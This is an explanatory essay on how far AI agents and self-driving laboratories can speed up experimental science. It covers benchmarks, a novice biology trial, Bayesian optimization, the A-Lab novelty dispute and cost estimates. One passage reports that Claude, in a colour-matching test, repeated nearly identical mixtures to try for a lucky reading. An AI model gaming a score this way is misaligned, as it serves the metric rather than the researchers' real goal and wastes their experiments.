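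AI agents are still weak at deciding what to do next in a real laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks built from the records of drug discovery and genomics projects. In each task, an agent saw everything the laboratory knew at some point and had to commit to the next step. Its choice was scored on 20 to 22 biologists' criteria for how well it matched the laboratory's decision. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the necessary knowledge.

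The test is small, and its makers work at Gamow Labs, a start-up with an interest in the subject. It also marks agents against what a laboratory actually decided, which was not necessarily the best choice, so an agent could lose marks for a good alternative. The timings are still informative. Astra took a median of five minutes per task, which is negligible next to an experiment that lasts weeks, so faster AI would save very little time. AI that chose experiments better would save much more, because each badly chosen experiment wastes weeks.

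### Predicting instead of measuring

Besiroglu expects simulations to replace some tests of cars, rockets and computer chips, and expects AI to learn from earlier trials to predict whether a drug is toxic. Amodei hopes that better cell and animal models, or even simulations, will reduce the number of attempts a drug needs in people.

Prediction should work best where scientists know the rules that govern a system. Engineers have good equations for how air flows round a wing, but nobody has the equivalent for a human liver, so a model of the liver has to learn from measurements. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) quotes Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, who doubts that biology will ever stop needing laboratory experiments. She acknowledges that this view is controversial, and she has a commercial interest in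 it because Ginkgo runs an automated laboratory.

Even when predictions can't replace experiments, they can keep bad candidates out of them. Suppose 10 out of every 100 drugs that would enter human trials actually work. A prediction that rejects 80 percent of the failures and keeps 90 percent of the successes leaves 27 drugs, of which 9 work. One trial in three succeeds instead of one in ten, so the same hospitals, nurses and volunteers produce more than three times as many medicines, though each medicine takes as long as before. These accuracy figures are only an example, and reaching them for a new kind of drug may require data from the trials that companies want to avoid.

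### More experiments at once

Besiroglu's third suggestion is to run experiments in parallel instead of one after another. Rather than launching one rocket, watching it explode and redesigning it for the following year, engineers could launch tens or hundreds of different designs at nearly the same time. This would save years, although many of the rockets would be wasted.

Running physical experiments in parallel saves time but takes more samples. Suppose engineers want to find which of 1,024 temperature steps is the highest a material can survive, and each test takes a month. If they test one sample at a time, each result halves the remaining range, and they finish in ten months with ten samples. If they test 31 samples at once, at evenly spaced temperatures, the first month narrows the range to 32 steps, and another 31 samples settle it in the second. That is five times as fast but takes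 about six times as many samples. Finishing in one month would take 1,023 samples, 961 more than finishing in two.

Running experiments in parallel saves time but requires more workers and equipment. Machines can help when an experiment is small and easy to repeat. In six months, the automated laboratory in Buntz's report ran more than 36,000 tests of ways to make a protein, with GPT-5 designing the experiments. The tests ran in six rounds, and each round had to finish before GPT-5 could learn from it. Trials with several thousand patients are harder to run in parallel, because researchers must find enough patients who agree to take part.

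Waiting limits progress less than Amdahl's law suggests when projects can run at the same time. In the drug example, each drug would still take 78 months even if the thinking took no time. But a company that started ten times as many projects would, after that delay, bring out ten times as many drugs a year, provided it had ten times the staff, equipment and volunteers and the new ideas were as good as the old ones.

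This is why Amodei can accept that experiments impose an unavoidable delay and still expect 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He believes that many of the major discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on each other. If he is right, shortages of lab workers and equipment limit progress more than waiting for experiments does, but the reverse is true if discoveries form long chains. Developing five drugs in sequence, each relying on lessons from the one before, would take over 32 years at 78 months each, however many other projects the company ran.

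### AI directing human hands

All of these replies except prediction need people at the bench, and AI could provide some of that labor by taking over the desk work of laboratory staff. If staff now spend 40 percent of their time at desks, moving them to the bench full-time would increase bench hours by two-thirds. In the drug example, that would cut the 27 months of hands-on work to about 16, if those steps go faster with more people. This gain can happen only once, because staff who work full-time at the bench have no desk time left to shift.

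Further growth would have to come from people outside laboratories, who would start as beginners. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of how much AI helped beginners in 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. They spent eight weeks on standard procedures such as growing cells, without a teacher. One group could use the internet. The other could also use the best chatbots of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, starting with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The trial was run for biosecurity reasons, since the same skills can be misused.

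Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three of the trial's core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. On cell culture alone, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded against 55 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6 times.

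The trial could easily have missed a useful benefit because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Given the actual rates, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They found that the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. Mid-2025 AI probably helped beginners a little but is unlikely to have made them several times more successful.

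Some of the reasons involve manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a video shows how to keep a sample clean or what healthy cells look like. Other reasons involve the chatbots, which often recommended the wrong materials to beginners who couldn't spot the mistake. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the chatbot to examine. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

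The gain from AI was much larger on computer tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, cites another study in which beginners with AI were about four times as accurate on digital biology tasks as beginners with only the internet. For laboratory work, the review still relies on the 2025 trial. Nobody seems to have published a similar trial with 2026 models. One of the people who ran the 2025 trial explains why in a post for METR (2026). The trial took a team of four more than a year, during which AI companies launched four leading models.

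The trial also differs from the scenario without robots in a way that makes AI look worse. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions, about four working weeks, and no human help. In a real laboratory, colleagues could show newcomers what to do, and most staff would already know how to use a pipette. Trained staff might need only good instructions.

The evidence that AI can make physical experiments more productive is encouraging but thin. Roberts's *CRISPR-GPT Turns Novice Scientists into Gene Editing Experts* describes two junior researchers who had never edited genes. Both succeeded with an AI tool guiding them, and one edited about 80 percent of the cells across four genes on the first attempt. This doesn't show how well they would have done with a good manual. OpenAI and the start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 revise a routine procedure for copying DNA over several rounds of experiments,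 and reported a 79-fold gain in efficiency. This procedure gives a clear result quickly, which makes it much easier to improve than a treatment for a disease that progresses slowly.

An AI that directs technicians also has to interpret their results, including failed experiments and ambiguous images. Tests built from the tidy charts in scientific papers may leave these out, so OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw data.

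Scientists may not want AI to direct their work. In design sessions for *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of AI help with physical research, most participants preferred an assistant that stayed in the background until they asked it something and interrupted only to prevent a critical error. They also liked the idea of spoken instructions that left their hands free. Such an assistant would reduce mistakes, but the speed of experiments would still depend on the people doing them.

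## How a self-driving laboratory works

Laboratories need fewer people at the bench if machines can run the experiments. Ordinary automated laboratories handle samples by machine, but people decide which samples to make. A self-driving laboratory also automates that decision, with software that uses each result to choose the next sample.

In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a small self-driving laboratory they built to mix food colouring. The colours have no value in themselves, but the task includes every step of the loop and is cheap to repeat.

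### Once round the loop

The researcher starts by giving the software a number to improve and a range of recipes to try. In the colour laboratory, a recipe is any mixture of red, yellow and blue dye and water that adds up to 250 microlitres, about five drops. The goal is a mixture that absorbs the same amount of light as a target mixture at three wavelengths. This step fails if the number doesn't capture what the researcher wants. For one target, the laboratory found two mixtures with similar readings at all three wavelengths but visibly different colours. The range may also leave out the best recipe or include some that the equipment can't make.

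The equipment then turns the recipe into a sample. A robot arm picks up a clean pipette tip, dispenses the four liquids into a small well in a plastic plate, and mixes them. Machines sometimes fail without anyone noticing. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that some of their devices gave no error message when they failed, so the AI running the experiment couldn't tell failure from success.

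Next, an instrument measures the sample and returns one or more numbers. The measurement can fail even when the sample is good. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory that photographs droplets to measure the angle at which their edges meet a surface. After a lamp moved slightly, the software returned no angle for two usable recipes.

The software adds the new result to the earlier ones and updates a statistical model, which predicts the outcome of every untried recipe. Bad data can mislead the search. The droplet laboratory's program recorded every failure as an angle of 180 degrees, far from the target of 65. It did this for the two recipes the camera missed and for one that called for more ethanol than the machine could supply. The eight suggestions after the impossible recipe all contained less than 20 percent ethanol, but the best result eventually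 came from about 50 percent, the highest level the machine could reach.

Finally, the software uses the model's predictions to choose the next recipe. It can get stuck testing small variations on a mediocre recipe. In one of the colour laboratory's runs, it settled on a narrow range of reds and never matched the target.

Each round of the colour experiment took about four and a half minutes of physical work, plus 16 seconds to choose the next mixture. Choosing instantly would have shortened each round by only about 6 percent.

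### How the software chooses

The most common method is Bayesian optimization, which combines a model that predicts outcomes with a rule for choosing which recipe to test next. The model is often a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar recipes give similar results. Its predictions are therefore less certain for recipes that differ more from those the laboratory has already tested. For each untried recipe, it gives a mean prediction, m, and a standard deviation, s, which measures the uncertainty.

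A widely used rule is expected improvement, the average amount by which a recipe would beat the best result so far, b, counting any result that falls short as zero:

EI = (m − b) · Φ(z) + s · φ(z), where z = (m − b)/s

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, which here equals the chance that the recipe beats b. φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. The first term is larger for recipes with good predictions, and the second is larger for those with uncertain predictions.

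Suppose a chemist wants to raise the yield of a reaction, meaning the share of the ingredients that becomes product. The best yield so far is 60 percent, and the model makes these predictions for three new recipes:

| Recipe | Predicted yield (m) | Uncertainty (s) | Chance of beating 60% | Expected improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, close to the best so far | 61% | 1 | 84% | 1.1 |
| B, unlike anything tested | 55% | 10 | 31% | 2.0 |
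| C, fairly close to the best | 58% | 2 | 16% | 0.2 |

The rule picks B because B could improve on the best recipe so far by a large margin, although it will probably turn out worse, whereas A can add only a point or two. Suppose B gives 52 percent. The model then predicts poor results for recipes like B with more certainty, their expected improvement falls almost to zero, and the rule picks A next. In this way the software alternates between exploring new recipes and refining good ones.

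The basic rule ignores the time an experiment takes. If B needed ten hours and A needed one, A would offer more than five times as much expected improvement per hour. Möller and colleagues recommend accounting for time, since a quick and fairly useful experiment can be better than a long one that is only slightly more promising. The formula also assumes accurate measurements. In *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, Volk and Abolhasani (2024) found in simulations that noisier data slowed the search. They warn that running more experiments often can't make up for imprecise ones.

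### What language models add

Bayesian optimization needs a specialist to write the code, choose the settings and connect the software to the instruments. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can do much of this from a description in ordinary English. They can also pick the first experiments using knowledge from the scientific literature and change the plan when something goes wrong. In the droplet laboratory, the AI system that Möller and colleagues built found that the recorded failures had skewed the optimization model. It proposed restarting the search with only the valid results, and the operator approved.

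Language models can also choose the experiments. Qin and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 the same three colour targets as a Bayesian optimizer, without telling it that the task involved colours. Claude matched the targets after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures. The optimizer needed 21 and 34 for the first two and had not matched the third after 48. But each method had only one attempt per target, and the optimizer had to start with 12 random mixtures, while Claude planned its first five. Once the remaining error was only measurement noise, Claude spent later rounds repeating nearly identical mixtures to try for a lucky reading, which would be useless in real research. Two of the five authors work for the robot's manufacturer.

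AI shows more weaknesses on harder problems. Möller and colleagues cite a catalyst study with 25 variables, in which people spent about 35 hours deciding what to test across 160 experiments and a language model spent about one hour. But the model tried a narrower range of recipes and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught, and the chemists found a better catalyst. Möller and colleagues also cite a study in which researchers randomly shuffled the results that AI agents received, and the agents performed about as well as before. They had evidently relied on what they already knew and learned little from the experiments.

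*ChemDeduce* (2026), a test in which language models identify unknown chemicals in a simulated laboratory, supports the same conclusion. The models wrote plausible plans but struggled to choose informative experiments and revise their hypotheses over several rounds. For now, a good approach is probably to have the language model set up and supervise the search while a statistical method makes most of the routine choices.

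### Kinds of equipment

Flow reactors pump dissolved ingredients through narrow tubes, where they react on the way to a sensor. The software changes the recipe by changing the pump speeds. Some of these laboratories use less than 0.2 millilitres per sample, which saves expensive materials and limits the damage if a dangerous reaction goes wrong. But the ingredients usually have to be dissolved, and the pumps can mix them only in certain proportions.

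Pipetting machines, like the one in the colour laboratory, measure liquids into plates with dozens or hundreds of wells. They suit much of biology and chemistry but usually can't handle reactions that finish almost immediately.

Many experiments need several instruments, so some laboratories use a robot arm to move samples between them. In Bai and colleagues' laboratory, an arm on a rail carries a plate from a pipetting machine to a sealer and then to an optical reader. The arm has to position the plate to within about a millimetre, and moving one instrument can stop the whole sequence from working.

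Cloud laboratories rent out automated equipment over the internet. The customer sends instructions, and the laboratory runs the experiment and returns the data. GPT-5 used one for the protein experiments described earlier. A small research group can use machines it couldn't afford to buy, but only for the procedures the laboratory supports. In *Science acceleration and accessibility with self-driving labs*, Canty, Bennett and colleagues consider both central facilities and networks of smaller laboratories as ways to give more scientists access.

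Mobile robots drive between instruments, including ones designed for people, so the laboratory doesn't have to rebuild everything around one robotic arm. Burger and colleagues built an early example, the "mobile robotic chemist," to search for catalysts. *Sustainable Materials Design With Multi‐Modal Artificial Intelligence* describes later systems that work in shared laboratories with existing instruments.

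### Where specialized automation ends

Someone has usually prepared the route, containers and tasks of a mobile robot that fetches samples from ordinary instruments, even though it may look like a general-purpose robot. According to *LabEvolver* (2026), existing self-driving laboratories typically need rigid layouts and structured interfaces, meaning that every device must accept commands in a fixed format. Roughly speaking, a machine goes beyond specialized automation when it can handle objects and situations that nobody prepared it for. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a laboratory can be well integrated but limited in the physical tasks it can do, or dexterous but hard for an AI agent to control.

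AI is starting to do some of the preparation. Bai and colleagues gave photographs of a laboratory and a scientific goal to an AI system based on GPT-6 Astra. The system built a simulation of the room, planned a robot arm's movements in it and refined them on the real arm. The arm could then open the spring-loaded drawer of an instrument designed for human hands and load a plate into it, which requires sub-millimetre accuracy. In another test, the laboratory lacked a holder for glass vials, so the AI designed one, 3D-printed it and had a robot arm install it.

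These were fixed arms with grippers that worked on benches with known equipment. The AI reduced the engineering work needed for each new experiment, but it didn't give the arms the range of a technician who can change a mouse cage, unblock a pump and then help in another room. Bai and colleagues tested coordination with mobile robots only in simulation.

People still did much of the work around the experiments. In Bai's laboratory, they mixed the starting solutions by hand, approved the plan and helped the AI find how deep a needle should go into a vial when the camera couldn't show it. They also stepped in when AI agents kept arguing. When Möller and colleagues' system ran a flow-chemistry laboratory, a technician had to confirm that the right vials were in the right places before any reaction could start. That experiment lasted more than five days, but the equipment ran for only 34 hours.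 It was idle mostly at night and during a stop of almost two days to prepare hardware.

### How to compare laboratories

Volk and Abolhasani define a laboratory's degree of autonomy by what people still do:

| Degree of autonomy | What people do |
|---|---|
| Piecewise | Carry results to the software and its choices back to the equipment |
| Semi-closed loop | Do some steps in each round, such as measuring samples or resetting equipment |
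| Closed loop | Set the goal but do nothing during the rounds |
| Self-motivated | Nothing, because the system also sets its own goals |

As of 2024, no laboratory had reached the last degree. *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* describes a different scale with five levels, from machines that do a single task, such as pipetting, to full automation.

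Neither scale measures how long a laboratory can run by itself. The colour laboratory was a closed loop, but someone would have to replace its 96 pipette tips after about eight hours. Volk and Abolhasani therefore recommend reporting running time with and without human help. One of their reactors could run for a month only if someone made a fresh batch of an unstable ingredient every two days.

Throughput is the number of experiments a laboratory completes in a given time. The theoretical figure can be much higher than the actual one. The same reactor could take 1,200 measurements an hour at full speed but took about 100 with the slower reactions in the study.

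The acceleration factor measures how well a laboratory chooses its experiments:

acceleration factor = experiments the reference method needs ÷ experiments the loop needs

Both methods have to reach the same target. Suppose one recipe in 100 is good enough. Someone picking recipes at random would need 69 tries for an even chance of finding one. If the loop typically finds one in 12 tries, its acceleration factor is about 6. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found published values from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6.

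The result depends heavily on the target. In one study of 3D structures designed to absorb impacts, the loop was 18 times as efficient as a systematic grid of tests when the target was the grid's best design, and 56 times as efficient when the target was the best design the loop had found in a set time. A related measure, the enhancement factor, needs no target because it compares the best results each method has found after the same number of experiments. The loop's advantage on this measure usually peaks after 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then shrinks, because even random testing eventually finds good recipes.

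Most published acceleration factors give little evidence of how much faster a loop is than a scientist. Of the 33 values that Adesiji and colleagues list, only seven come from new physical experiments, and the rest come from computer simulations or replays of old data. Most compare the loop with random or grid testing, and only two involve human choices. Both are 1.3, but one compares people with random testing, and the other comes from a problem with a single variable, where human intuition works well. The loop may have a larger advantage when there are more variables. In a test with ten variables, 50 expert chemists did better over the first five experiments, but the software was ahead on average by the fifteenth.

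The acceleration factor does not measure time either. If each test took a month, a loop that ran 12 tests in sequence would take a year, while a laboratory with enough equipment could run all 69 random tests in parallel and finish in one month. Testing one recipe at a time therefore works much better for experiments that take minutes than for those that take months.

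## What self-driving laboratories have achieved

Self-driving laboratories have been running for nearly two decades. Their best-documented successes are better recipes for things researchers already knew how to make, while claims of discovery have held up less well. Their effect on growth depends less on how many experiments they run than on whether the results are correct and lead to something a factory can use.

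### Adam and the mobile chemist

Adam, the early robot scientist, looked for the genes that encode certain enzymes in baker's yeast. Biologists believed that the reactions these enzymes catalyze take place in yeast but didn't know which genes were responsible. Adam's software proposed candidate genes. Its robots then grew yeast with and without each gene, added various nutrients and compared how the two strains grew.

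King, Rowland and colleagues (2009), in *The Automation of Science*, report that Adam tested 20 such hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Twelve were new and passed a statistical test. Another six already had strong support in scientific literature that was missing from Adam's database.

Growth is indirect evidence, so people purified the proteins made by three of the genes and tested them directly. All three tests supported Adam's conclusions, but one concerned a gene already in the literature. Ten of the 12 new findings therefore rested on growth data alone. King and colleagues accept that the knowledge was "of a modest kind", though they think identifying the three genes may solve a 50-year-old puzzle. Adam could start more than 1,000 experiments a day, with a technician to restock it and deal with breakdowns. The paper gives no estimate of how long biologists would have needed.

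At Liverpool in 2020, a robot that drove around an ordinary laboratory searched for mixtures that use light to make hydrogen from water. It ran 688 experiments in eight days, choosing among recipes with ten variables. *A Mobile Robotic Chemist*, by Burger, Maffettone, Gusev and colleagues, reports that the best mixtures were six times as active as the first ones. A weaker starting recipe would have made that ratio larger, and the comparison doesn't show how much progress a chemist would have made in the same eight days.

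### The dispute over A-Lab

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders. Its robots mix and heat the ingredients and measure how the product scatters X-rays. Software then checks the X-ray pattern for the target compound and changes the recipe if it doesn't find it. In *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future* (2023), Berkeley Lab said A-Lab could process 50 to 100 times as many samples as a person. Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab* put the cost at $2 million and the capacity at up to 200 samples a day.

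In the run that made it famous, A-Lab performed 21 experiments a day for 17 days. The team reported 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted, according to Chemistry World. A few months later, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that none of the materials was new.

Their main objection was that the predicted compounds had each element in its own set of positions in the crystal, whereas in real crystals different elements often share the same positions at random, as potassium and sodium can in a mixed salt. The random version is often a known material, and its X-ray pattern can look almost the same as the predicted one's. Leeman and colleagues judged that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials of this kind. They argued that anyone claiming a new material must also check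 whether known ones explain the measurements equally well, and that automated analysis of X-ray patterns was not yet reliable enough.

Gerbrand Ceder, who helped lead the A-Lab team, conceded that a person could analyse the patterns better. He said the aim had been to "demonstrate what an autonomous laboratory can achieve", according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. In 2026 the team corrected the paper. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain in *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to the software that proposed the recipes, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound that the software had seen in training and reanalysed the other 40 claimed successes by hand. They confirmed 36 and found the X-ray evidence for four inconclusive. These changes lowered the success rate from 71 to about 63 percent. Independent reviewers checked the new analysis.

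The two groups still seem to disagree about how many products the software identified correctly, since Leeman and colleagues thought it had misidentified most of them. But the claim of discovery no longer stands. A-Lab remains good evidence that robots can make a specified compound from a list of ingredients, often without help. It took more than two years to settle what the 17 days of experiments had produced.

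In *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, a review of 28 automated workflows, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that a laboratory can raise its throughput without improving the evidence for its claims. They recommend counting attempted experiments, valid experiments and confirmed claims separately rather than judging a laboratory by a single acceleration factor. By that method, A-Lab ran about 357 experiments, made 36 confirmed products and, if Leeman and colleagues are right, found no new materials.

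### What the acceleration factors compare

Even simple acceleration factors are scarce. Adesiji and colleagues found 111 studies of self-driving laboratories, of which only about 40 percent tried to measure the benefit. These are the seven factors that come from new physical experiments:

| Goal of the search | Compared with | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
| Films that withstand heat and light | A grid of tests | 2.5 |
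| Tougher structures, with simulation data to start from | The same software without the data | 10 |
| Nanoparticles with chosen optical properties | Random tests | 10 |
| Structures as tough as the grid's best | A grid of tests | 18 |
| More active catalysts | Random tests | 20 |
| Brighter quantum dots (tiny crystals that emit light) | 150 recipes spread evenly over the range | 37.5 |
| Structures as tough as the software's best | A grid of tests | 56 |

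These seven results have a median of 18, three times the median of all 33 published factors. That could mean simulations and replays of old data understate the benefit, but seven results are too few to tell, especially since three come from the same research group's work on tough structures.

For quantum dots, researchers trained the software on the results of the 150 evenly spread recipes, and it then beat the best of them after four more experiments. The factor of 37.5 is 150 divided by 4, which leaves out the training experiments. Counting them, the software needed 154 experiments.

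None of the seven compares the software's choices with a scientist's. In the test against 50 chemists, which replayed existing data, the software found the best recipe within 50 experiments, and none of the chemists found it at all.

A laboratory can also gain by working faster. In *Self-driving labs are the new AI asset*, a 2024 news item reposted by Human Progress, the chemical engineer Milad Abolhasani and his colleagues claimed that their self-driving laboratory let them learn more about a catalytic reaction in five days than researchers typically do in six months. Taken literally, that is a speed-up of about 36 times. The figure combines the effects of better choices, quicker experiments and round-the-clock work, and it relies on the developers' own estimate of normal practice.

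### GPT-5 and cheaper protein

GPT-5 also designed protein experiments that Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory carried out. The aim was to make protein cheaply in a liquid that contains the working parts of cells but no living cells. Smith, Wong, Donovan and colleagues (2026), in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, report a cost per gram 40 percent below the previous best and 27 percent more protein per litre. R&D World gives the new cost as $422 a gram, which implies a previous best of about $700.

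OpenAI and Ginkgo ran the study themselves and released it as a preprint. They used a single protein, a fluorescent one that is a standard test in the field because instruments can measure its glow. The 40 percent figure is relative to earlier published work, so it doesn't measure how much GPT-5 contributed. Another method of choosing experiments might also have beaten the old recipe with 36,000 reactions on the same machines.

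*Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations*, published at about the same time, makes that plausible. Researchers used a conventional statistical plan to test 1,231 recipes for the same process, and arrived at a simple mixture of 12 components that costs about $60 per gram of protein. The two prices are not directly comparable, because the $60 covers only the reagents. But the cheaper recipe also worked for more than 20 proteins, with different users and in different places, which is much stronger evidence that it is useful.

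Khalil, Elsawah and colleagues (2025) automated this search before GPT-5 was used for it. In *An AI-driven workflow for the accelerated optimization of cell-free protein synthesis*, they describe a loop in which ChatGPT-4 wrote the software that designed the experiments.

In *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), OpenAI argues from its result that "in much of life science, the bottleneck is iteration", a bottleneck that autonomous laboratories are built to remove. The experiment supports this for procedures that finish quickly and produce a clear numerical result. In most of biology, scientists would first have to find a measurement that gives such a result.

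### More recent laboratories

In November 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described AutoDNA, a laboratory where AI agents design and run DNA experiments from one typed instruction. It can operate more than 20 types of equipment, and people only restock and service it, according to Freedom Bunker's *China's New 'AutoDNA' AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026). The laboratory matched experts' yields in making DNA and ran several protocols at once 3.2 times faster. It also stored digital data in DNA and recovered it without error, and identified a cancer mutation that doctors had already detected. These are demanding tests of the machinery, but they mostly reproduce what experts can already do. The team has released its code, which should help others check the results.

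*Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, a UA.News article relaying TechCrunch's account, describes the two companies' attempt to find a new reaction that would join two common molecular building blocks in a single container. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Molecule.one's model, Maria, took three days to produce an idea and a plan. Chemists adjusted the plan, and robots then ran 384 experiments, nearly all of which failed.

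Chemists later found that the first round had failed because two ingredients used in almost every experiment were incompatible, which neither they nor the AI had noticed beforehand. One AI-proposed experiment without the problem ingredient had worked, so the team replaced the ingredient and succeeded in 37 of 96 new attempts, then in six of seven final ones. The project took a month. If the result stands up, it is a better example of discovery than A-Lab's, although so far only the team's own preprint supports it. About four-fifths of the experiments were in the failed first round, which the AI planned and people had to diagnose.

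At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, a successor to Adam produced 1,933 hypotheses about yeast and 16 amino acids. The researchers chose hypotheses about five of the amino acids to test and found several effects, including that one compound partly protects yeast from formic acid, as The Brighter Side of News reports in *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*. People still did some of the physical work.

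Government laboratories are also connecting AI to their robots. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's AutoLabs turns a scientist's goal into instructions for a robot and checks them for errors, but it still needs an expert to supervise, according to Rock-Torcivia's *Inside AutoLabs* (2026). Robots also break down, and repairing them is one of the jobs still left to people, as described in Sisson's *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026).

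### Which experiments are within reach

The studies that Adesiji and colleagues reviewed cover catalysts, batteries, solar cells, nanoparticles, thin films and the strength of printed structures. Most of these experiments use small samples, and an instrument can score the result without a person's judgement. Fewer of the studies are in biology, and those mainly involve DNA, proteins and microbes. None involve patients, farm animals or crops in fields.

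Nobody seems to have measured what share of all experimental work such laboratories could do. In the illustrative ten-year drug project, only nine of the 27 months of hands-on work came at the stage of finding a compound and testing it on cells. If machines did that work instantly and AI did all the thinking, the project would take 69 months rather than the 78 it would take with AI alone, raising the speed-up from 1.5 times to 1.7. Animal studies and human trials would take up most of the remaining time.

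Even where robots can do every step, the speed of the chemistry limits how fast a laboratory can run experiments, as two materials laboratories show. PoLARIS, built by researchers at North Carolina State and Brown universities, makes light-emitting crystals in flowing droplets. It ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, or one every six minutes, according to *When the Laboratory Chooses Its Next Experiment*, an Arabic report in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. A newer version of A-Lab, for materials that air would spoil, needs about 76 minutes of handling per sample and then an average of 21 hours of heating. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes two furnaces that hold six samples each, which allows at most 14 samples a day. More furnaces would raise that number, but it would still take almost a day to get each round's results to the software that learns from them.

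Optimists expect self-driving laboratories to handle more kinds of experiment because AI can now do some of the engineering. In the Toronto laboratory where Bai and colleagues had AI agents develop new robot skills, the agents assembled an experiment with 96 reactions and 19 robotic stages. The researchers aim to save each skill so that other laboratories can reuse it. If that works, adding a new kind of experiment would become much cheaper, though laboratories would still need equipment that can perform it.

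### What an experiment costs

Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, gives the optimists' view of costs in Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*. He says that people, space and equipment now make up 95 percent of the cost of laboratory research. With automation, he expects reagents to make up 90 percent and each dollar to yield ten times as much data.

Kelly's percentages imply that even larger savings are possible. Reagents account for $5 of an experiment that costs $100 today. If that $5 became 90 percent of the total, the experiment would cost $5.56, an 18-fold reduction. The cost could not fall more than 20-fold unless experiments also used less material, as droplet reactors do. Kelly's company sells this service, and his percentages are not an independent measurement.

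Low costs also depend on keeping the machines busy. Spread over five years of daily use, A-Lab's $2 million cost comes to about $5.50 a sample at its advertised 200 samples a day, but $52 at the 21 a day in its reported run. These figures exclude ingredients, electricity and staff.

### From a droplet to a factory

A recipe that works in a droplet may fail in a tank, where heat and oxygen spread differently. The $60 protein recipe gave an encouraging result when its developers scaled it up from 15 microlitres to 4 millilitres and supplied extra oxygen, as the cost fell to $39 a gram. But a 1,000-litre industrial tank is 250,000 times the size of that 4-millilitre batch. PoLARIS's crystals also need more development and testing before industry can use them.

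A further problem with solid materials is that the powder a robot makes is often not in the form engineers need to test. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) gives the example of thermoelectrics, which turn heat into electricity. Researchers usually have to press the material into a dense block and cut it to shape before measuring it. The proposed remedy is to build laboratories that make dense samples in the right shape from the start. Software can also optimize for what matters to manufacturers, as GPT-5 did when it minimized cost per gram. Even with both remedies, people would still have to build and run a pilot plant.

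### From one task to a research programme

An acceleration factor of 6 means that one search needs a sixth as many tests. If such searches took up 30 percent of a research programme and nothing else changed, the whole programme would run only 1.3 times as fast. Connor Coley, who works on AI for chemistry, writes in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories* (2026) that AI has sped up the design of molecules, but "the bottleneck to practical impact is not a lack of ideas".

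The optimists' best reply is that cheap experiments would relieve this bottleneck. In the example where unlimited thinking could at most double research input, ten times as many experiments would raise the limit to twenty times current input. The benefit is much smaller if automation reaches only some experiments. If half of them became ten times as plentiful while the other half stayed the same, and the two halves substituted for each other no better than thinking does for experiments, the limit would be about 3.6 times current input.

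The data from self-driving laboratories may also be more useful than any single recipe. In *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis*, Fei and colleagues (2026) used A-Lab to heat many pairs of ingredients to predict the temperature at which each pair starts to react. Chemists without robots could also use such predictions to plan a synthesis. Abolhasani proposes connecting laboratories so that each can learn from the others' results and avoid repeating their experiments. Acceleration factors leave out such gains, which could make them too low as a guide to a whole field, while comparisons with random testing make them too high.

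## Whether automated research runs out of ideas

Even with unlimited AI researchers and cheap experiments, research would face two kinds of diminishing returns. If a thousand teams looked for a better battery electrolyte, the liquid that carries charge between the electrodes, many would read the same papers and test the same salts. Together they would learn much less than a thousand times what one team would, and λ captures this crowding. Once a team had found the best common salt, the next improvement would require a rarer salt or a more complicated mixture, and β captures this rising difficulty.

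Spreading research over time avoids the loss from crowding, but not the loss from problems getting harder. If λ is 0.5, ten teams working for a year make about 3.2 times as much progress as one team does in a year, while one team working for ten years makes ten times as much, as long as the problem gets no harder. Automated research would pack many years of human effort into a short time, so crowding could matter much more than it has for human researchers.

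### How many researchers can work at once

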